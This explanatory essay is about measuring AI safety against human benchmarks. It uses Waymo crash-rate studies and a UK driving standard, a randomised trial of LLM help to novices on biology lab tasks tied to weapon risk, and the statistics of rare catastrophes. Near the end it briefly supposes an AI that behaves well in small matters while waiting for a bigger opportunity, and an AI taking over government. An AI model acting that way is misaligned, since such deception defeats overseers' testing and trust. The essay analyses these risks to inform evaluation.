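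The Law Commissions, which review British law, suggested three possible standards. A vehicle could be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers overall, but they disagreed beyond that. The Department for Transport proposes the careful and competent driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

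Official statistics don't single out careful and competent drivers, so the draft describes their behavior, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, which is a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The department rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large self-driving fleet to supply the data, some police forces have had trouble recording collisions, and the results would arrive only after the vehicles were on the road. These are good reasons, but without a target the department has to assume that vehicles which drive like careful people will crash as rarely as careful people do. A vehicle could pass a test of behaviour and still make mistakes that an examiner of human drivers would not think to look for.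 The annual monitoring required by law might reveal such mistakes, but only after they happen.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

American cities have the data that Britain lacks. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo robotaxis drove with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and built human benchmarks from police reports and state mileage figures. The Department for Transport cites an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes from this research. It also reports Waymo's claims of 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

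Waymo conducted that research itself. Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Their preprint, which they have submitted to a journal, covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and 222 billion human miles in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

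| Crashes | Waymo's number | Waymo's rate compared with humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
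| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |
| Causing a non-fatal injury | 14 | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but some rows contain very few crashes. The result for cyclists looks very different from Waymo's claim of an 82% reduction. This may be partly because Waymo's figure counts only crashes with injuries, while the table includes any crash that a person would probably have reported. Companies must also report even trivial contact with a cyclist, which rarely reaches police records when a human is driving.

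The results also vary by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco estimate is based on 25 crashes, and a rough 95% interval runs from 4% to 58% lower. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that is based on two crashes, and one fewer would have made it 48% lower.

The agreement between the two studies is reassuring about their methods, but it isn't a second test of the cars, because Teoh and colleagues took their mileage from Kusano and colleagues' paper and the studies cover mostly the same trips. The Department for Transport cites a different kind of evidence, research on insurance claims. Using Waymo's data on 25.3 million miles, this research found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers generally.

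Waymo has since published its own figures through June 2026, by which time its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its benchmark predicts for average human drivers, a difference of 55. That implies its cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

No other operator publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Kusano and colleagues'. But a company whose cars had twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix, so this method can't show whether driverless cars crash less.

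### How the choice of benchmark changes the result

The result depends most obviously on which crashes count. American rules required companies to report nearly any physical contact, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes, including about a third of those with injuries. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted the "maybe" cases as crashes to avoid flattering the cars. Their figures make it possible to calculate what other choices would have shown:

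| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every driverless crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would clearly have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is an unfair comparison because it counts Waymo's minor scrapes but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Kusano and colleagues correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. If a third of injury crashes go unreported, for example, the correction raises the human injury rate by half. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that companies do.

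Using careful drivers as the benchmark would also change the result. If they crash half as often as the average driver, Waymo's overall rate would be 36% below theirs instead of 68% below the average, but its San Francisco rate would be 30% above theirs. If they crash only a third as often as the average, Waymo would barely match them overall. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, so the evidence that Waymo crashes less often than average drivers doesn't establish that it would meet the British standard.

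Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans' doesn't by itself make a vehicle "safe", because the human figure includes impaired and aggressive drivers. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the human record. His complaint is fair when the alternative to a robotaxi is an ordinary driver, but less persuasive when a better driver or a better robotaxi is available.

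A fair benchmark must also cover similar roads. Waymo's driverless cars did not carry passengers on motorways in those years, so both studies had to adjust for that. Teoh and colleagues left motorways out of the human figures, but their San Francisco benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Injuries would tend to be rarer on slower roads, whoever was driving.

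Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were also empty, so the injury figures are a poor guide to how safe a passenger would be. Empty cars still help a city that wants fewer people injured, provided the company doesn't put too many of them on the road.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

In the driving studies, Waymo chose where and when its cars would operate, and researchers then looked for comparable human driving. In a randomised trial, researchers don't have to look for a comparable group because they assign access to the AI at random.

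Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks, which represent skills that could help with medical research or making a biological weapon. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

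Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They added this analysis after the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Still, it suggests a modest benefit and makes a tripling of the success rate unlikely for these models and users.

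Other results also point to modest help. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but these results aren't independent, because people had to pass the earlier steps to reach the later ones. On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

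The lack of a clear difference in the main result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Both estimates of the baseline were roughly two or three times the actual rate.

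Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded the work. They advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These precautions made the main result difficult to bias.

### What the internet-only group stands for

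The internet-only group represents a novice who has a search engine, online textbooks and videos but no language model and nobody to ask. The researchers blocked AI companies' websites and search engines' AI summaries, and participants could read online forums but not post in them. This baseline is close to the world before chatbots, whereas a marginal-risk test would let the comparison group use rival companies' models.

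A baseline without AI is becoming harder to create. Even with these restrictions, four people in the internet-only group said they had occasionally used AI to help them. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but a longer trial that let people work at home would probably have more cases like this. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, researchers will have to create AI-free conditions deliberately.

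Both groups also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial therefore measures how much AI helps with particular skills under favourable conditions, not how likely a novice is to make a weapon with or without AI.

Participants began with mid-2025 models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", because later models and tools may help more and people may get better at using them. Their participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

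The trial may in one respect overstate the help the public could get from the same models, because the researchers used versions without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests. That was a sensible way to measure what the models could do, but it didn't measure the products as sold.

A trial of newer models needs its own comparison group. Its participants may differ from the earlier ones in ability and in experience with AI, so results for a 2026 model can't be compared directly with the 6.6% from 2025. The internet-only result may still remain a useful baseline for a while, since textbooks and videos change more slowly than AI does.

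### Rare disasters

Driving studies and laboratory trials work well when the outcome happens often, is limited in scale and can recur in separate cases. Researchers can count a crash in Phoenix and continue the study, and a few dozen crashes are enough to show a large difference in crash rates.

Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data, but 50 million miles are too few to say much about deaths. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have had an average of only 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, and none about a third of the time.

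A rule of thumb gives the amount of evidence needed. After $n$ trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Waymo's cars would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that they are less deadly than average drivers. A large fleet can drive that far in a year or two. But people would have to run an AI for 3,000 years without it causing a global catastrophe to show in the same way that its chance of causing one is less than one in a thousand each year.

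The laboratory trial has the same limitation. Suppose AI enabled one novice in a thousand to do something extremely dangerous that they could never have done alone. A group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including such a person, and even if it did include one, the average success rate would hardly change. If a million novices used the model, about a thousand of them would have this ability.

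Researchers can partly get around this by measuring events that come before a disaster, as Hong and colleagues did with intermediate steps and road-safety researchers do with minor crashes. This helps only if the early events predict the disaster. A car that rarely has minor crashes may also rarely have fatal ones, but the link is weaker for an AI that behaves well in small matters because it is waiting for a bigger opportunity.

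### A world with no control group

Other cities and earlier years give a fair idea of what would have happened in a city without a company's robotaxis. If an AI changes the whole economy or takes over much of government, there is no other civilisation without the AI to compare with, and earlier decades are a poor substitute because so much else would have changed.

Forecasts can fill some of the gap, but the biology trial gives reason for caution. Its forecasters had to predict only eight weeks of work in a single laboratory, and they still put the baseline at nearly twice its true value. They learned of their error within months, when the results came in, but if people build advanced AI, no one will be able to check a forecast of what fifty years without it would have been like.

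Governments could create something like a control group by allowing an AI in some regions before others. This could work for crashes, exam results or hospital waiting times, where most of the effects stay in the region. It would not work for a pandemic engineered with the AI's help, because the disease would spread to the comparison regions.
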